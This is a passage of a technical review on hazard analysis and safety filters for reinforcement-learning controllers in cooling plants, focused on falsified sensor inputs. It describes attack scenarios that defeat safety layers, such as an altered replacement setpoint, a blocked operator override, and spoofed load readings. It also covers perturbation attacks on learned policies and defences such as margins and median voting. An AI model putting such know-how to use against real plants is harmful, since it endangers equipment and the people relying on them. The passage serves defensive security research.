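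In this scenario, the safety layer works as designed and the loss still occurs. A plant with no learned policy would have the same weakness, but the trace shows that switching to conventional control does not necessarily make the plant safe. An analyst who checked only the readings named in the limits would also have missed this weakness, because none of the limits covers the chiller's status.

The safety layer could also replace a safe setpoint with a warmer one. Suppose it accepts chiller setpoints between 42 and 47°F from the policy and replaces anything outside that range with 44°F. An attacker changes the replacement value to 52°F, the warmest the chiller accepts, and leaves everything else alone. Nothing happens until a hot afternoon, when the policy sends a setpoint of 41°F. (It can do so only if its own list of limits is looser than the safety layer's, which is possible wherever the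 two work from separate lists, as they did at Google.)

The safety layer rejects the policy's 41°F setpoint and sends 52°F to the chiller. The water warms, and the policy, which receives correct readings of this, sends another very cold setpoint. The layer again replaces it with 52°F, so each attempt to cool the building now warms it.

If the rule for switching to the fallback controller is intact in this scenario, that controller takes over once the supply water is too warm, and its setpoints do not go through the altered check. The water cools, the policy regains control and the cycle can start again. To cause lasting harm, the attacker would have to alter the switching rule too, or choose a day so hot that a single warm spell is enough.

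In the last scenario, the operator gives a safe command that has no effect. Staff in the server room phone the operator to say it is getting hot, and the operator switches the policy off. Suppose the switch sends a request to the safety layer, and an attacker has removed the rule that acts on it. The screen shows "manual" because it displays the request, while the policy's setpoints keep reaching the chillers. The table has no cell for this failure because the operator gave the right command at the right time. Leveson and Thomas make such failures a separate part of the search for loss scenarios.

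The aircraft design has a similar dependence. The pilot's steering commands go straight to a selector, but the selector uses them only when the monitor signals it to. However, Hobbs and colleagues have the selector report its state separately from the monitor, so the pilot would see a contradiction if the monitor reported that the pilot was in control and the selector reported otherwise. In the cooling plant, the equivalent would be for each chiller to report the setpoint it is holding.

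### Drawing choices that change the result

The tables above treat the safety layer as a controller, but an engineer could just as naturally draw it as a filter between the policy and the local loops. Leveson and Thomas advise analysts to leave the intermediate parts of a command path out of the first diagram, such as the encoder, network switch and satellite that a drone's commands pass through. An analyst who treated the safety layer as another intermediate part would leave it out too, and the table would lose a row.

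Some of the lost scenarios would reappear later, such as the altered replacement value, which is one reason a safe setpoint might not reach the chiller. But the premature return of control to the policy would be easy to miss, because a filter on a wire doesn't switch between controllers. The engineer might also be left out of the diagram, since nothing in it would have limits to edit.

Hobbs and colleagues call their safety layer a filter but draw it with many features of a controller, including settings, an on/off switch and a status report to the pilot. They say their analysis showed the need for several of these signals. It also led the team to debate whether the filter or the crew's interface should check changes to the permitted airspace during flight, since a new boundary could be invalid if the plane were already too close to it. They chose the interface, so that the pilot would learn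 of a problem before the new boundary reached the filter. This is reasonable for a test that assumes no adversary, but the check would not detect a boundary that someone changed after it left the interface.

The drawing of shared sensors matters at least as much. Hobbs and colleagues say that safety filters of this kind are designed to be completely independent of the controller they supervise. Yet in their list of signals, the same position reports go to the network, the filter, the monitor and the pilot. The filter's logic is independent, but its information is not. (The pilot can at least look out of the window, and should have the other plane in sight throughout.)

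In the cooling plant, one thermometer sends the supply temperature to the policy, the safety layer, the fallback controller and the operator, so a single false reading can mislead all four. A functional diagram makes this clear if it shows one thermometer with four branches. If it shows four separate arrows, each labelled "supply temperature", an analyst would tend to consider one false reading at a time, and the safety layer would seem to provide a check on the policy.

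Showing only one path has the opposite drawback. An attacker might change the reading after it branches, so that the screen is wrong but the policy's input is right. With four recipients, there are 15 combinations of who receives a false reading. The single path suggests the one in which all four do, and the separate arrows suggest the four in which only one does. Neither drawing suggests the other ten. In one of those, the safety layer and the operator receive a false temperature while the policy and the fallback controller receive the true one. The safety layer or the operator may then overrule the controllers below them, which have the correct reading. An analyst therefore needs to mark both the sensor and the points where its signal divides.

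Hobbs and colleagues also usefully apply the four types of error to both feedback and commands. A position report, for example, can be unsafe because it is inaccurate or never arrives. Including feedback brings falsified inputs into the analysis before the search for causes. One remedy they derive is a "reasonableness check" by both the sender and the recipient. Like the gates in the hotel project, this check would stop an absurd value but let through a plausible false one.

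### DeepSTPA and the existing studies

The structure so far treats the learned policy as a single box. Qi, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *STPA for Learning-Enabled Systems*, think this is too coarse. They reviewed 31 papers that applied STPA to systems with learned components. Most of the papers analysed only the system in operation, although the cause of a bad decision may lie in the training data or the design of the model, and none looked inside the learned component.

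DeepSTPA extends the control structure with control loops for the stages of development: preparing the data or simulator, then training, evaluating and deploying the model. It also divides the model into its neural-network layers, the successive steps of its calculation, and treats each as a part that can contribute to a hazard.

Qi and colleagues applied DeepSTPA to an automatic emergency brake controlled by reinforcement learning. In the development process, they identified errors such as an incomplete reward function, which might omit a secondary goal. Inside the model, they identified a layer that extracts too little information from its input, and a gap between the value the network assigns to its chosen action and the highest value available.

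Qi and colleagues rate DeepSTPA as "comprehensive" in identifying hazards and causes and ordinary STPA as "partial", though they rate DeepSTPA as slower and more difficult. This is weak evidence that DeepSTPA is better, because they made the ratings themselves and their baseline was another team's earlier analysis of a braking system. They also reason that a diagram with more control actions will produce more unsafe ones, which is true of any larger diagram. A fairer test would give the same system to separate teams and count the serious hazards each found.

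For the cooling plant, the development loops are the more useful addition. When a team retrains the policy daily, as in the Trane trials, a diagram of operation alone shows how a falsified reading affects today's setpoint but omits its effect on tomorrow's policy. Dividing the network into layers helps security less, because a false temperature is false before it enters the network and every layer may process it as designed. Some of the errors found inside the model are also not clearly control actions. The size of a layer, for example, is a design decision and would be clearer listed as a cause of the wrong braking command.

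None of the 31 papers in the review studies a process plant or building controller. The systems they study include cars, ships, drones, robots, cranes and a smart television. Five papers cover security as well as safety, four of them on road vehicles and one on aviation. Only two model the development process as well as operation, and both are among those five. Qi and colleagues separately cite work from 2018 that adapted the theory behind STPA to the cybersecurity of industrial control systems, so industrial control systems and learning-based systems each have some literature.

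An STPA-Sec study of a learned process controller may still exist. The review stops in 2023 and searched titles and abstracts for a few general terms such as "machine learning". It does not include the aircraft analysis by Hobbs and colleagues, which appeared in 2022, so it could also have missed a study of a chiller or a distillation column.

### Mission phases in place of a control structure

RL-STPA replaces the control structure with the phases of a mission. Senczyszyn and colleagues justify this by arguing that a policy trained end to end has no internal parts for an analyst to draw, and that examining every possible state and action would take too much computation. To find the phases, they divide the mission by time, group states in which the network behaves similarly, and consult experts. They then test the trained policy in each phase under disturbances such as sensor noise, delays,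 slow actuators and wind. The results define the conditions in which the policy may operate and guide further training.

They demonstrated the method on a simulated delivery drone, dividing its flight into take-off and navigation, obstacle avoidance, and landing. The published results cover only obstacle avoidance. With a single tree in the way, the drone succeeded in every flight in still air and in a wind of 2.25 m/s. Its success rate fell to 95% at 4.5 m/s, 55% at 9 m/s and 40% at 18 m/s. With a cluster of three trees, the success rate was 90% even without wind.

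The evidence Senczyszyn and colleagues present does not support their conclusion that the drone is safe to deploy in winds up to 4.5 m/s, provided that other conditions closely match its original training. Each test they describe consisted of 20 flights, and 19 successes in 20 are compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 25%. In still air, the drone also came closer to the tree than the permitted 0.25 metres. They had defined this as a hazard but counted the flights as successes because no collision followed. They later changed the reward to penalise close passes and added wind to the training, but do not report how the retrained drone performed.

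A cooling plant may run for months, without the clear beginning and end of a delivery flight. Operating modes are the obvious substitute for phases, such as a quiet night, a morning start-up, a hot afternoon and a day with one chiller under repair. This would work for many tests, and similar states can be grouped without a timetable.

But testing each mode separately from ordinary starting conditions would miss what carries over from one mode to the next. A building that has been too warm all morning enters the afternoon with heat stored in its walls, and a chiller that has just stopped may have to stay off for a while. The plant also relies on sensors to identify its mode. If a falsified load reading makes a hot afternoon look like a quiet night, the policy will apply behaviour that passed its tests for the quiet night. Testing each mode with correct readings would not reveal this.

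RL-STPA also leaves out the rest of the plant. It has no control structure, so it cannot represent the operator, the engineer or a safety layer that someone has altered. It could supply evidence for the policy's row in the table, but an analyst would still need the other rows.

Random disturbances are a poor substitute for an attacker. Suppose a thermometer's errors are independent and normally distributed, with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 0.5°F. The chance that twelve readings in a row, an hour's worth, are all at least 0.5°F too low is about one in four billion. An attacker can produce that pattern by subtracting 0.5°F from each of twelve accurate readings.

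Attackers can also coordinate several signals, and a grid of tests cannot cover all the combinations. For a policy with 50 inputs, testing just three values of each would require about 7 × 10²³ runs. Senczyszyn and colleagues limit the number of runs by concentrating on critical regions, and they suggest that future versions should direct the search towards high-risk conditions, which would make the method more like an attack. They also cite a separate method with a similar name, STPA-RL (Chang, Kwon and Kwon, 2024), which uses reinforcement learning to help find loss scenarios. A program rewarded for reaching a hazard would imitate an attacker better than random noise does.

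Random tests are still useful when the policy fails them. If ordinary noise in a thermometer leads to unsafe setpoints, an attacker who controls that thermometer can do at least as much harm. Passing the tests is much weaker evidence of security, because an attacker may find a harmful pattern that noise almost never produces. The drone study lists sensor noise and delay among the disturbances to test but reports results only for wind and obstacles, so it provides neither kind of evidence about sensors.

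### Complete questions without probabilities

The main strength of an analysis on paper is that it is systematic. If Leveson and Thomas are right that there are only four types of error, an analyst who checks a command for all four has not overlooked a type. However, this guarantee covers only the commands in the diagram. If the engineer had been missing from the cooling plant's control structure, even an analyst who filled in the table carefully would not have considered a relaxed limit that nobody restored. Someone who knows how the plant really operates, including the informal arrangements, has to check the diagram.

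The method does not estimate likelihood. Leveson and Thomas rank results by the importance of the losses they lead to. This ranking puts a server failure above wasted energy but cannot distinguish between two ways of causing the same server failure. Counting how many things an attacker must change gives a rough comparison. The false chiller status requires one change. The altered replacement value requires one for a temporary rise in temperature and probably two for a lasting one. The blocked override does nothing unless something else is already warming the building. These counts do not measure likelihood either, because one well-protected rule may be harder to change than three exposed readings.

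The diagram also cannot show whether a scenario is physically possible in the time available. The chiller-status scenario causes a loss only if the server room overheats before someone walks to the basement and sees that the second chiller is off. That depends on the heat the servers give off, the volume of cold water in the pipes and the size of the false reading, none of which appears in a control structure.

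## What a safety layer can guarantee when its inputs are false

An analyst can use a control structure to show that a false reading leads to warm water, but needs the safety layer's rule and the size of the reading's error to calculate how warm the water gets. Control theorists have proved that several designs keep a plant within its limits whatever the learned policy commands. The most important assumption here behind these proofs is that the layer receives the true state of the plant, or a reading whose error has a known bound.

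### Five designs and their assumptions

Lui Sha developed the Simplex architecture in the 1990s so that engineers could use a complex controller without verifying it. Simplex pairs the complex controller with a simple one that they can verify. The engineers first work out the recovery region, the set of states from which the simple controller can still keep the plant within its limits. A switch lets the complex controller run the plant only inside that region and otherwise transfers control to the simple one. The fallback controllers at Google and in the Trane trials play a similar role, but a switch that acts only after a limit is broken acts later than Simplex would.

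Suppose a second chiller takes ten minutes to start, and the supply water warms 0.2°F a minute in the meantime. The switch has to act at 43°F to keep the water at or below 45°F. If the thermometer reads 2°F too low, the switch acts when the water is already at 45°F, and it reaches 47°F before the chiller starts. The proof behind Simplex is still valid, but it assumes a correct reading and an accurate estimate of how fast the water warms.

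Shielding, which Alshiekh and colleagues applied to reinforcement learning in 2018, suits rules about the order of events, such as a limit on how often a chiller may start and stop. Engineers write the requirement in formal logic and model the plant as a finite set of states and the possible moves between them. An algorithm works out in advance which actions could lead to a violation from each state. During operation, the shield either offers the policy only safe actions or replaces an unsafe one. The shield is guaranteed to prevent violations only if the model includes everything the plant can do and the shield has the correct current state. If a falsified signal shows a stopped chiller as running, the shield applies the list of safe actions for the wrong state.

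Dalal and colleagues, also in 2018, proposed a layer that projects an unsafe command onto the nearest safe one. The layer predicts each quantity that has a limit with a learned linear formula, which adds the effect of the command to the present reading. For example, suppose the water is at 44°F, the limit is 45°F, and each degree added to the setpoint raises the next reading by half a degree. If the policy asks to raise the setpoint by 4°F, the formula predicts 46°F, so the layer allows only 2°F. An error in the present reading carries over to the prediction.

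A control barrier function, *h*, measures how far the plant is from a limit. It is positive inside the limit, zero at it and negative beyond it. The filter allows the plant to use up only a fraction γ of the remaining distance in each step:

h(next state) ≥ (1 − γ) · h(present state)

For the 45°F supply limit, *h* is 45 minus the water temperature. With γ at 0.5, water at 43°F may warm to 44°F in the next step and to 44.5°F in the one after, so it approaches 45°F without passing it. If the thermometer reads 2°F too low, the water approaches 47°F in the same way.

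The filter also needs a safe command to exist at every step. *Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions* (Cosner, Singletary and colleagues, 2021) ensures this with a backup controller. A program simulates what would happen if the backup took over now. It accepts the current state only if the simulated plant stays within its limits and ends in a region where the backup can keep it indefinitely.

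A predictive safety filter, developed by Wabersich and Zeilinger, searches at each step for a sequence of commands that starts with the one the policy chose, respects every limit and ends in a state the plant can safely maintain. If no such sequence exists, the filter changes the first command as little as possible until one does. This design relies more heavily on prediction than the others, so it needs an accurate model as well as a correct starting state.

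*A Review of Safe Reinforcement Learning Methods for Modern Power Systems* (Su, Wu and colleagues, 2024) lists projection, shielding and safety layers among the methods that guarantee hard limits, but does not include barrier functions. The review treats barrier functions as a way to change how a policy learns, whereas the filter above checks each command after the policy has chosen it, so this classification need not contradict the theorem behind barrier functions. Su and colleagues also caution that limits that hold in theory may fail in practice because the model differs from the real system.

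They find it straightforward to enforce limits on actions (action constraints) and difficult to enforce limits on the next state (observation constraints). This distinction matters even more when readings are false, because an action constraint holds whatever the sensors show, as long as nobody has altered the rule.

### Safety layers designed for cooling

Yu, Hui and colleagues (2021), in *District Cooling System Control for Providing Operating Reserve*, simulated a system modelled on one that cools 12 buildings in Hengqin, China. The system has to keep its power below a cap for 15 minutes to help the electricity grid. A learned policy shares the chilled water among the buildings. A safe layer predicts the power by multiplying the total flow by the temperature difference between returning and supplied water, and by a constant for the chillers' efficiency. If the predicted power exceeds the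 cap, the layer reduces the flows.

Yu and colleagues treat the return temperature as known. In their starting conditions, the water leaves at 3°C and returns at 12°C, a difference of 9°C. If the return thermometer read 11°C, the layer would calculate with a difference of 8°C and permit nine-eighths of the correct flow, putting the true power 12.5% over the cap. If it read 13°C, the layer would cut the flow to nine-tenths of what the cap allows, and the buildings would warm up for no benefit to the grid. A wider margin below the cap would protect against the low reading but make the buildings even warmer when the reading was high.

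Wang and colleagues propose a safety layer for data centres that uses a model of heat flow to adjust the policy's commands while the policy learns. They claim "fewer safety violations" rather than none, which is reasonable because the model has to be fitted to operating data. In their simulated data hall, the air entering the servers has to stay at or below 27°C. The layer can check this observation constraint only with a sensor and a prediction.

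*Anytime-Competitive Reinforcement Learning with Policy Prior* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2023) gives data-centre cooling as one motivation, although its experiments concern the scheduling of computing work. The method keeps the learned policy's actions close to those of a trusted rule-based policy. At every step *h*, it guarantees that

J ≤ (1 + λ) J† + h·b

where J is the total cost so far, J† is the cost that the rule-based policy would have incurred, and λ and b set how much extra cost is acceptable. In a cooling plant, the cost could measure how far temperatures have strayed from the desired range. The proof assumes that the program observes the true state and knows how sharply the plant and the costs can respond to a change. With a falsified temperature, the rule-based policy chooses an action for the wrong conditions, and the method holds the learned policy close to that action.

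### The margin that a false reading requires

The size of the danger follows from a short calculation. Let x be the true state, x̂ the reading and a the command. The safety layer accepts the command when g(x̂, a) ≤ 0, where *g* is the amount by which the command exceeds the limit. Suppose that *g* changes by at most L for each unit of change in the state, and that the reading is wrong by at most e. Then, for any command the layer accepts,

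g(x, a) ≤ g(x̂, a) + L · |x − x̂| ≤ L · e

The true value can therefore be over the limit by as much as L·e. To rule this out, the layer has to demand a margin of the same size and accept the command only when

g(x̂, a) ≤ −L · e

A rule that changes steeply with the state has a large L and needs an accurate sensor. A rule that ignores the state, such as a fixed cap on the setpoint, has an L of zero, so it needs no margin and still holds under any falsified reading.

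The measurement-robust barrier functions of Cosner and colleagues apply the same idea to a moving plant. Their condition is the ordinary barrier condition with an extra margin of

(L₁ + L₂ + L₃ · ‖u‖) · ε

Here ε is the largest possible error in the estimated state, and ‖u‖ is the size of the command. L₁ is the maximum rate at which the plant's own contribution to the change in *h* can vary with the state. L₂ and L₃ are the corresponding maximum rates for the permitted speed of approach to the limit and for the effect of the command. The expression in brackets is the L of the simpler calculation. It grows with the size of the command because an error in the estimated state also distorts the command's predicted effect.

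One test used a simulated Segway, a two-wheeled balancing vehicle, that had to stop before a line. Its position reading was always 0.4 metres short of its true position. With a safety filter that had no margin for this error, the vehicle crossed the line after three seconds, although its estimated position never did. With the margin, the vehicle stayed behind the line.

Engineers normally take the error bound from the sensor's specification or from calibration, but a stated accuracy of 0.2°F applies only if nobody has tampered with the thermometer. An attacker who can replace the reading can make the error as large as the safety layer will accept, so the bound has to come from something else, such as another sensor or a test of whether the reading is physically plausible.

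### A limit that depends on the load

Consider a plant that cools only a data hall and can therefore use warmer water than the office building in the earlier examples. Its safety layer allows a chilled-water setpoint of at most

13 − 4 × load fraction, in °C

where the load fraction is the heat load as a share of the plant's maximum. At full load the limit is 9°C, and with no load it is 13°C. The equipment also has a fixed cap of 13°C. The rule changes by 4°C per unit of load, so L is 4.

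On a hot afternoon, the true load fraction is 0.9, and the setpoint may be at most 9.4°C. An attacker changes the load reading to 0.3. The layer now allows setpoints up to 11.8°C, which is 2.4°C too warm. This matches the formula, which multiplies the 0.6 error in the reading by 4. The fixed cap of 13°C does not stop a command of 11.8°C.

Now suppose the layer uses a second, trusted load measurement that is always within 0.1 of the true load. In the worst case, it reads 0.8 and the layer allows 9.8°C. The worst excess falls to 0.4°C, and a margin of 0.4°C would remove it.

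| What the layer uses | Highest setpoint it could accept at a true load of 0.9 | Excess over the true limit of 9.4°C |
|---|---|---|
| Correct load reading | 9.4°C | None |
| Load reading falsified to 0.3 | 11.8°C | 2.4°C |
| Fixed cap only | 13.0°C | 3.6°C |
| Trusted measurement, accurate to 0.1 | 9.8°C | 0.4°C |
| Trusted measurement with a margin of 0.4°C | 9.4°C | None |
| Full load assumed at all times | 9.0°C | None |

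Two rules in the table need no load reading. One assumes full load, which gives the coldest water, and the other puts a fixed cap on the setpoint, which allows the warmest. Engineers have to set the cap high enough for the mildest conditions, so it gives the least protection when the load is highest. As with the house thermostat, capping the setpoint does not limit the water temperature if the chiller's own thermometer reads too low.

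The excess also depends on how the layer uses the trusted measurement. Suppose the layer still calculated the limit from the original load reading and used the trusted reading only as a check, rejecting any pair more than 0.1 apart. If the trusted reading was 0.1 too low, an attacker could set the original reading another 0.1 below it. The total error would be 0.2, and the excess would be 0.8°C instead of 0.4°C.

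In a data hall, an electricity meter can provide the second measurement. Wang and colleagues note that all the electricity the computers use eventually becomes heat that the cooling system has to remove. The meter therefore gives an estimate of the load without using the water thermometers or the flow meter. Lighting and heat from outdoors would make the estimate slightly inaccurate, which is one reason to allow a tolerance. The assumption that the meter can be trusted fails if the same attacker can also change its reading.

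### Checks that share a sensor

How much safer a plant becomes when engineers add a second check, as they often do, depends on whether the two checks fail independently. Suppose each misses a dangerous command once in a hundred times. If their failures are independent, both miss it once in 10,000 times. If both miss it only when the thermometer they share is wrong, they fail together, and the rate is still one in a hundred. These rates don't apply to an attacker, who causes the failures deliberately. The attacker has to change one reading if the checks share a thermometer, or two readings, kept consistent with each other, if they don't.

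Using different methods for the checks does not protect against a false reading that they share. A fixed alarm limit, a barrier function and a neural network can all process the same false temperature correctly and approve the same command. In the Trane trials, the ten networks of the ensemble filter received the same 50 readings, so they count as one check against a falsified reading.

The fallback controller has the same problem if it reads the falsified sensor. In the load example, a conventional sequence that resets the setpoint according to load would also choose warm water at a reported load of 0.3, so switching to it would not correct the error. Simplex and the backup controllers of Cosner and colleagues depend on the simple controller being able to recover the plant, which requires usable feedback. A fallback that doesn't use the suspect sensor avoids this problem. For example, it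 could run a second chiller and hold 9°C regardless of load until someone has checked the instruments.

### Why three sensors tolerate one false value

If two thermometers disagree, a program can detect a problem but can't determine which reading is correct. With three, it can use the median, the middle value when the readings are sorted. Suppose the water is at 45°F and two sound thermometers read 44.8°F and 45.1°F. If an attacker sets the third to 40°F, the median is 44.8°F, and if the attacker sets it to 60°F, the median is 45.1°F. If the attacker chooses a value between the two sound readings, that value is the median, but it is within 0.2°F of the true temperature.

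One false value cannot move the median outside the range of the two sound readings, so the error bound e stays at the accuracy of a sound thermometer. But a false value can pull the mean out of that range. With the false reading at 40°F, the mean of the three is 43.3°F, and a more extreme value would move it further.

The median needs 2s + 1 sensors to tolerate s false readings. Three thermometers give no protection if two give false readings, or if all three signals pass through one device where an attacker can change them together. Someone could also alter the rule that takes the median.

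*Safety of Linear Systems under Severe Sensor Attacks* (Tan, Ong et al., 2024) uses a more general version of this result that covers sensors measuring different quantities. A plant is observable if its model and a short history of commands and readings are enough to determine its state. If up to s sensors may be false, the true state is certain only if the plant remains observable after the loss of any 2s sensors. This is because two plausible states would each match the readings from at least all but s sensors, so both would match the readings from at least all but 2s. If those remaining sensors are enough to determine the state, the two states must be the same.

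Three thermometers in one pipe meet this condition for one false reading, but two do not, because at least one must remain after any two are lost. Tan and colleagues show that if the plant remains observable after the loss of any s sensors, but not any 2s, the readings narrow the state to a finite number of candidates. With less redundancy, there can be infinitely many candidates, and an attack may be undetectable from the data.

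These results assume linear equations, which describe a real cooling plant only approximately. *Secure Safety Filter Design for Sampled-data Nonlinear Systems under Sensor Spoofing Attacks* (Tan, Ong and colleagues, 2025) extends the results to nonlinear plants whose controller holds each command until the next sample, as a cooling controller does for five minutes at a time. In this setting, the attacker may know everything about the plant and the defence but can falsify only a fixed set of at most s sensors. The extension still requires an accurate model of the plant, which the Trane team did not have.

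Checking every possible set of false readings takes a lot of computation. With 50 readings, there are 19,600 sets to check if three may be false, and about 10 billion if ten may be. *Computationally Efficient Safe Control of Linear Systems under Severe Sensor Attacks* (2025) addresses this problem for linear systems.

### Safety filters under sensor attack

The theory led to a flight test in *Secure Safety Filter* (Tan, Sundar and colleagues, 2025). The filter looks for states that could explain the recent commands and sensor readings if one sensor were false. From the commands that would be safe in every such state, with a margin for ordinary noise, it picks the one closest to the main controller's proposed command.

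The drone had two copies of each position and velocity reading, eight measurements in all, and had to stay inside a square. With an ordinary barrier-function filter, it left the square in simulation when the attacker froze one position reading at a constant or scaled it down. Random noise and a small shift did not take it outside. On the real drone, a larger shift also took it outside. With the secure filter, the drone stayed inside the square or returned to it in every test.

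The flight test is weaker evidence than it looks because the second set of readings was an exact copy of the first, and the attack changed one of the two sets. The drone carried a second set of sensors, but Tan and colleagues left a test with independent readings for later work. Two real sensors would differ slightly even without an attack, so the filter would have more states to allow for.

The guarantee also assumes that a single command is safe in all the candidate states. When the filter found no such command, it told the drone to stop moving. A cooling plant has no equivalent fallback, because the servers keep producing heat whatever the plant does. Suppose one thermometer shows water close to freezing and another shows it far too warm. Less cooling could overheat the servers and more cooling could freeze a coil, so no setpoint is safe in both cases. The plant would need a third measurement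 or an operator to check on site.

*Peak Bounds for the Estimation Error under Sensor Attacks* (Stafström, Arnström and colleagues, 2026) considers an attacker who controls every sensor but wants to avoid an alarm. Many controllers use an estimator, which predicts the state from a model and corrects the prediction with each new reading. A detector raises an alarm when a reading differs too much from the prediction. If the attacker keeps every difference just below the alarm threshold, the readings no longer correct the estimate, and its error can build up.

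In one example, a simulated system with two state variables, the estimation error cannot exceed 1.22 in normal operation. Under an attack that triggers no alarm, the bound is 19.37, about sixteen times as large. The attack drove the system to an unsafe state when the barrier-function filter had a margin for only the smaller error. A filter with a margin for the larger error kept the system safe.

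In this example, the detector's threshold is just high enough to avoid all false alarms. Lowering it reduces the error an attacker can cause, but no threshold would reduce it enough. If the attacker sends readings that match the predictions perfectly, the estimate runs without correction, and the bound is still about 5.

Stafström and colleagues also prove that the error under attack is bounded only if the plant settles down by itself. Chilled water temperature normally levels off when the setpoint and load are constant, so the error there should have a finite bound, though it may be too large to be useful. In a chemical reactor whose reaction speeds up as it gets hotter, a small hidden error could keep growing. Such a plant would first need a local controller that uses correct readings to stabilise it.

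One suggested defense is to design the estimator to depend less on the sensors. In 100 randomly generated systems, this brought the bound under attack closer to the normal bound, but usually made the normal bound larger. In the extreme case, an estimator that uses no sensor data is unaffected by false readings, but it also can't use accurate readings to correct its estimates.

*Safety Under State Uncertainty* (Nanayakkara, Ames and Tabuada, 2025) constructs robust barrier functions without knowing how large the error in the state is, and demonstrates them in simulation. This would help with a sensor of unknown quality, but it can't fully solve falsification, because a reading that could take any value carries no information about the plant. The safety layer could then guarantee only commands that are safe in every state.

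Andersson and Dán (2026), in *Active Bayesian Inference for Robust Control under Sensor False Data Injection Attacks*, try to identify compromised sensors and switch them off. Their method updates the probability that each sensor is compromised as alarms come in, and probes the system with commands chosen to help distinguish between competing explanations for the alarms. On an inverted pendulum, it outperformed the methods they compared it with, especially in long attacks. The result concerns the accuracy of the state estimate and does not guarantee that the pendulum stays within a limit. Probing would also be slower in a cooling plant, where the water may take many minutes to respond.

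None of these filters was tested on a cooling or chemical plant.

### What the layer is worth and what its margins cost

An engineer can check the rule 13 − 4 × load for every load and setpoint in a few minutes, whereas a learned policy with 50 inputs has too many combinations of readings to test. The water stays within the limit if the rule is right, the load reading is within its tolerance and the chiller follows its setpoint. This holds however bad the policy is, even if it learned from poor data, is running in conditions outside its training or is itself given a falsified reading. A technician can check the three requirements because they involve only a few instruments and constants.

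This is a strong argument for a safety layer even though its inputs can be false. It also shows that the inputs the layer reads most need protection. In the load example, one trustworthy meter bounds the harm from false values in all the readings that reach only the policy.

The argument depends on the layer staying small. A layer that contains ten neural networks, or a learned formula for the plant's response, is harder to verify than a one-line rule. Even short rules need checking. In the paper by Yu and colleagues, the formula for reducing the flows applies the power cap only to the correction and leaves out the flow that the layer is correcting. This is probably a slip in the text, since they explain that the total power must not exceed the cap. A reader can find the error in one line of algebra, which would be impossible with an error inside a neural network.

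Safety margins increase energy use. A layer that does not rely on load measurements has to assume full load and hold the setpoint at 9°C or below. On a night with a load fraction of 0.3, the water could safely be at 11.8°C, so the plant runs 2.8°C colder than it needs to. An ideal refrigerator releasing heat at 30°C would need about 17% more work to remove the same heat at the lower temperature. With the trusted meter and a margin of 0.4°C, the limit that night would be between 11.0 and 11.8°C, and the extra work would be at most about 5%. The figures for a real chiller would differ, and savings in pumping could offset part of the extra energy use.

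Engineers also come under pressure to loosen wide margins, just as engineers in the Trane trials loosened limits that proved too strict. An engineer who sees the plant running 2.8°C too cold every night may edit the rule without knowing that the margin was there to guard against a false reading.

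## Simulation experiments with falsified inputs

The margin formula depends on L, which measures how steeply a rule responds to its reading and is hard to calculate for a neural network. Researchers therefore measure the response by experiment, giving a simulated controller false readings and recording what happens to the simulated plant.

### What the attacker may change

The usual threat model, a statement of what the attacker knows and can do, lets the attacker change what the policy observes, within a bound. The policy's weights, the numbers that training fixed in its network, stay as they were. Huan Zhang and colleagues gave this model its standard form in 2020, in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations*. With *s* for the true state, ŝ for the falsified one, π for the policy and *f* for the plant's response, the attacker's problem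 is:

minimise E[ Σ γᵗ r(sₜ, aₜ) ]  subject to  aₜ = π(ŝₜ),  ‖ŝₜ − sₜ‖ ≤ ε  and  sₜ₊₁ = f(sₜ, aₜ)

The attacker minimises the same total reward that training maximises, and can choose only the reported state ŝ. Chen, Arnold and colleagues (2021) use a similar model for electricity grids in *Understanding the Safety Requirements for Learning-based Power Systems Operations*, and point out that the system evolves from its true state, not the reported one. For example, if the supply water is at 45°F and ε is 2°F, the attacker may report anything from 43 to 47°F, but the water warms or cools from 45°F.

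Researchers often scale every reading from 0 to 1, so an ε of 0.05 limits changes to 5% of a reading's range. They use this bound in place of a detector, assuming that someone would notice a larger change.

Attackers also differ in what they know. A white-box attacker has a copy of the policy's weights, while a black-box attacker sees only the policy's input readings and output commands. In other threat models, the attacker can change the reward or the command. The survey *Enhancing Security in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) cites attacks of both kinds.

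### Random errors in room temperatures

The experiment closest to a cooling plant used random false values rather than deliberately chosen ones. In *Learning-based Framework for Sensor Fault-Tolerant Building HVAC Control with Model-assisted Learning*, Xu, Fu and colleagues (2021) trained a policy to set the airflow in a simulated building every 15 minutes, using August weather from Riverside, California. The policy had to keep rooms between 19 and 24°C at low cost. Every minute, with a fixed probability, the simulator replaced a room's temperature reading with a random value between 10 and 40°C.

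In a building with one zone, the temperature was outside the comfort band 0.08% of the time when the readings were correct. The rate rose to 1.2% when a tenth of the readings were false and to 11.2% when four-fifths were. In a building with four zones, the zones were outside the band between 36% and 60% of the time when four-fifths of the readings were false.

The four-zone building's energy cost fell by 27% over the same range, presumably because the policy was cooling less. A manager who watched only the energy bill would have mistaken the fault for an improvement.

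If a room is at 22°C, a simple rule that rejects any reading more than 2°C from the last accepted one would discard about 87% of these false values. The policy in the comparison had no such rule, and its commands went straight to the ventilation system. The experiment measures how a policy performs without a basic check on its inputs. It doesn't isolate a weakness of learned control, because a thermostat that received the same random values would also have made many wrong decisions.

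### Small changes chosen for their effect

An attacker who chooses the false values can do more with smaller changes. *A Novel Bifurcation Method for Observation Perturbation Attacks on Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Broda-Milian, Dagdougui and Al-Mallah, 2024) tested this on policies that charge and discharge the battery of one simulated home. The policies received 31 readings and forecasts, including weather, electricity prices and consumption. With correct readings, a policy that chose from 20 fixed charging levels scored 0.88 for electricity use, 12% below the score of 1 that the home would get without a learned controller.

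One attack altered about 99% of this policy's commands but raised its score only to 0.91. Most of the new commands differed only slightly from the old ones, for example by making charging slightly slower. Another attack pushed the policy towards the worst command at every step and raised the score to 3.27, but it changed temperature readings by several degrees each time, which would be obvious to anyone who checked them.

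Broda-Milian and colleagues then designed an attack solely to reverse the command, so that the battery charged when it should have discharged. They tested it on a policy that could choose any charging rate. The attack changed readings by at most 5% of their range, reversed 95.7% of the policy's commands, and raised the policy's score to 1.24. An attack of the same size that was not designed to reverse commands reversed 27% of them and resulted in a score of 1.02. The home would have used less electricity with the policy switched off in both cases.

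The number of altered commands is a poor measure of harm. An attacker could alter every chiller setpoint in the cooling plant by a tenth of a degree with no effect, but could overheat the servers by raising a few setpoints on a hot afternoon.

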